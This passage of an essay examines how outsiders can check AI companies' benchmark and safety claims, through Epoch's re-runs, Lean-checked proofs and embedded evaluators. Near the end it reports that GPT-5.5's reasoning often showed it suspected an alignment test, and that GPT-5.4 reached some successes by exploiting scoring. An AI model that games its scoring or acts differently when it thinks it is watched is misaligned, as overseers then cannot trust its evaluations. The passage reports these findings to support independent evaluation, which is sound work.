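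How much a signature should raise a reader's confidence also depends on whether the signer ever refuses. Suppose a reader thinks 60% of withheld methods are sound. If the signer approves every sound method and half of the unsound ones, a signature should raise her confidence to 75%. If the signer approves everything, it should stay at 60%. Readers can rarely tell these signers apart, because refusals tend to stay private. Signers could help by publishing how many requests they have turned down.

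Contracts can also limit what the organizations that sign them may disclose. For more than a month, a contract kept Epoch, the independent body behind FrontierMath, from saying who had paid it.

### Running the test again

An outsider can also repeat a test without publishing its contents. Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, with the scores that companies had reported for the same models.

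| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. Mistral's figure came from a third party that the company had endorsed, so only seven scores were self-reported. Those seven were 1.1 points higher than Epoch's on average, which could easily be chance. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so the check could detect an exaggeration in a single score only if it was at least about four to six points. Epoch also tested only one model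 per company, on one benchmark.

A re-run can't detect contamination either, because a model that memorised the answers will do equally well for the company and for Epoch. Like the independent re-run of CovidSim's code, a re-run with a matching score confirms the reported number but doesn't establish what the number means.

A re-run may produce a different score for innocent reasons. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 on FrontierMath and got about 10%, against the 25% OpenAI had announced in December (TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* dates the result to 18 April). *Nobody's Perfect* quotes Epoch's three possible explanations. OpenAI might have used better software around the model or more computing power, and the two had used different sets of problems, 180 in one case and 290 in the other. The re-run showed that customers shouldn't expect 25% from the model they could buy, but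 it couldn't show whether OpenAI's figure was honest.

Outside evaluators therefore need to know the original settings, or at least publish their own. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks them to report the software, tools, computing budget and number of attempts, subject to security and confidentiality. It cites a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget tenfold improved a model's performance at hacking simulated networks by up to 59%. OpenAI benefits when outsiders test its models at their best, but the advice is also good for safety, since attackers will not limit themselves to a small budget.

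### Claims that come with their own proof

Readers can check some claims without trusting whoever made them. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Outsiders can't use the model and don't know how OpenAI trained it, but they can run the checker on a Lean proof. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions.

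The computer checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a human still has to confirm that the statement means what the English version claims. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no number satisfies, the theorem becomes trivially true, and the checker will accept the proof. Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading a proof. The manuscripts without Lean proofs have not been checked by computer in this way, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

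A correct proof also doesn't show how the model found it. Readers can't tell from the manuscripts alone how many problems the model tried and failed to solve, how much computing it used, or how much people helped. The proofs are good evidence that the model can do this kind of mathematics, but not of how often it succeeds.

Epoch AI has designed tests that address this problem. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems, unsolved as of August 2026 and written in Lean, that a model must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. The list is fixed in advance, so failures are counted along with successes. The problems can be public because there are no answers to leak until someone solves them. There is also no answer key that could contain errors, though a problem could still be mistranslated into Lean. Another set, described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, includes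 only open problems whose solutions a computer can verify.

Few claims about AI risk can be proved by demonstration. A company could prove that its model finds security holes by demonstrating an attack that uses one, though it should give the details only to the software's maker. But a demonstration can't prove that a model is unable to help someone make a weapon, because the next tester might succeed with a better prompt. Forecasts can't be proved this way until the predicted date arrives.

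### Evaluators inside the company

To check such claims, an outsider needs to see what the company sees. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

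On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) adds that Trump planned to name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

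An embedded evaluator, unlike the other substitutes, could check whether the company published all its results or only the good ones. She could count the abandoned tests and see which settings the staff tried first. An auditor who visits once and works from documents the company selects would learn much less.

These commitments are only weeks old, so the best evidence of what access achieves comes from earlier work. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, see models' reasoning traces since GPT-5. Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test when a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. Someone who saw only the answers would have been more reassured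 than the evidence justified. Similarly, when METR reviewed GPT-5.4's attempts and excluded successes that came from exploiting the scoring, its estimate of the model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6.

OpenAI chose to share those traces and could stop. A voluntary accord has the same weakness, since it can't force a company to accept an auditor it dislikes. An auditor that the company picks and pays also has a reason to avoid losing the client. Readers will need to know who appoints the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether they can publish without approval, but in the past reports that Staufer and colleagues compared, companies disclosed less about how they chose and paid evaluators than about any other topic.

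One model is the Health Effects Institute, which used joint public and industry funding to arrange the re-analysis of Harvard's air pollution study, so that neither the researchers nor their critics picked the referee. Philanthropy can also fund checks. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a general grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. The grant makes Epoch less dependent on the companies whose scores it checks, but Coefficient Giving also pays for work on AI risk and so has its own views.
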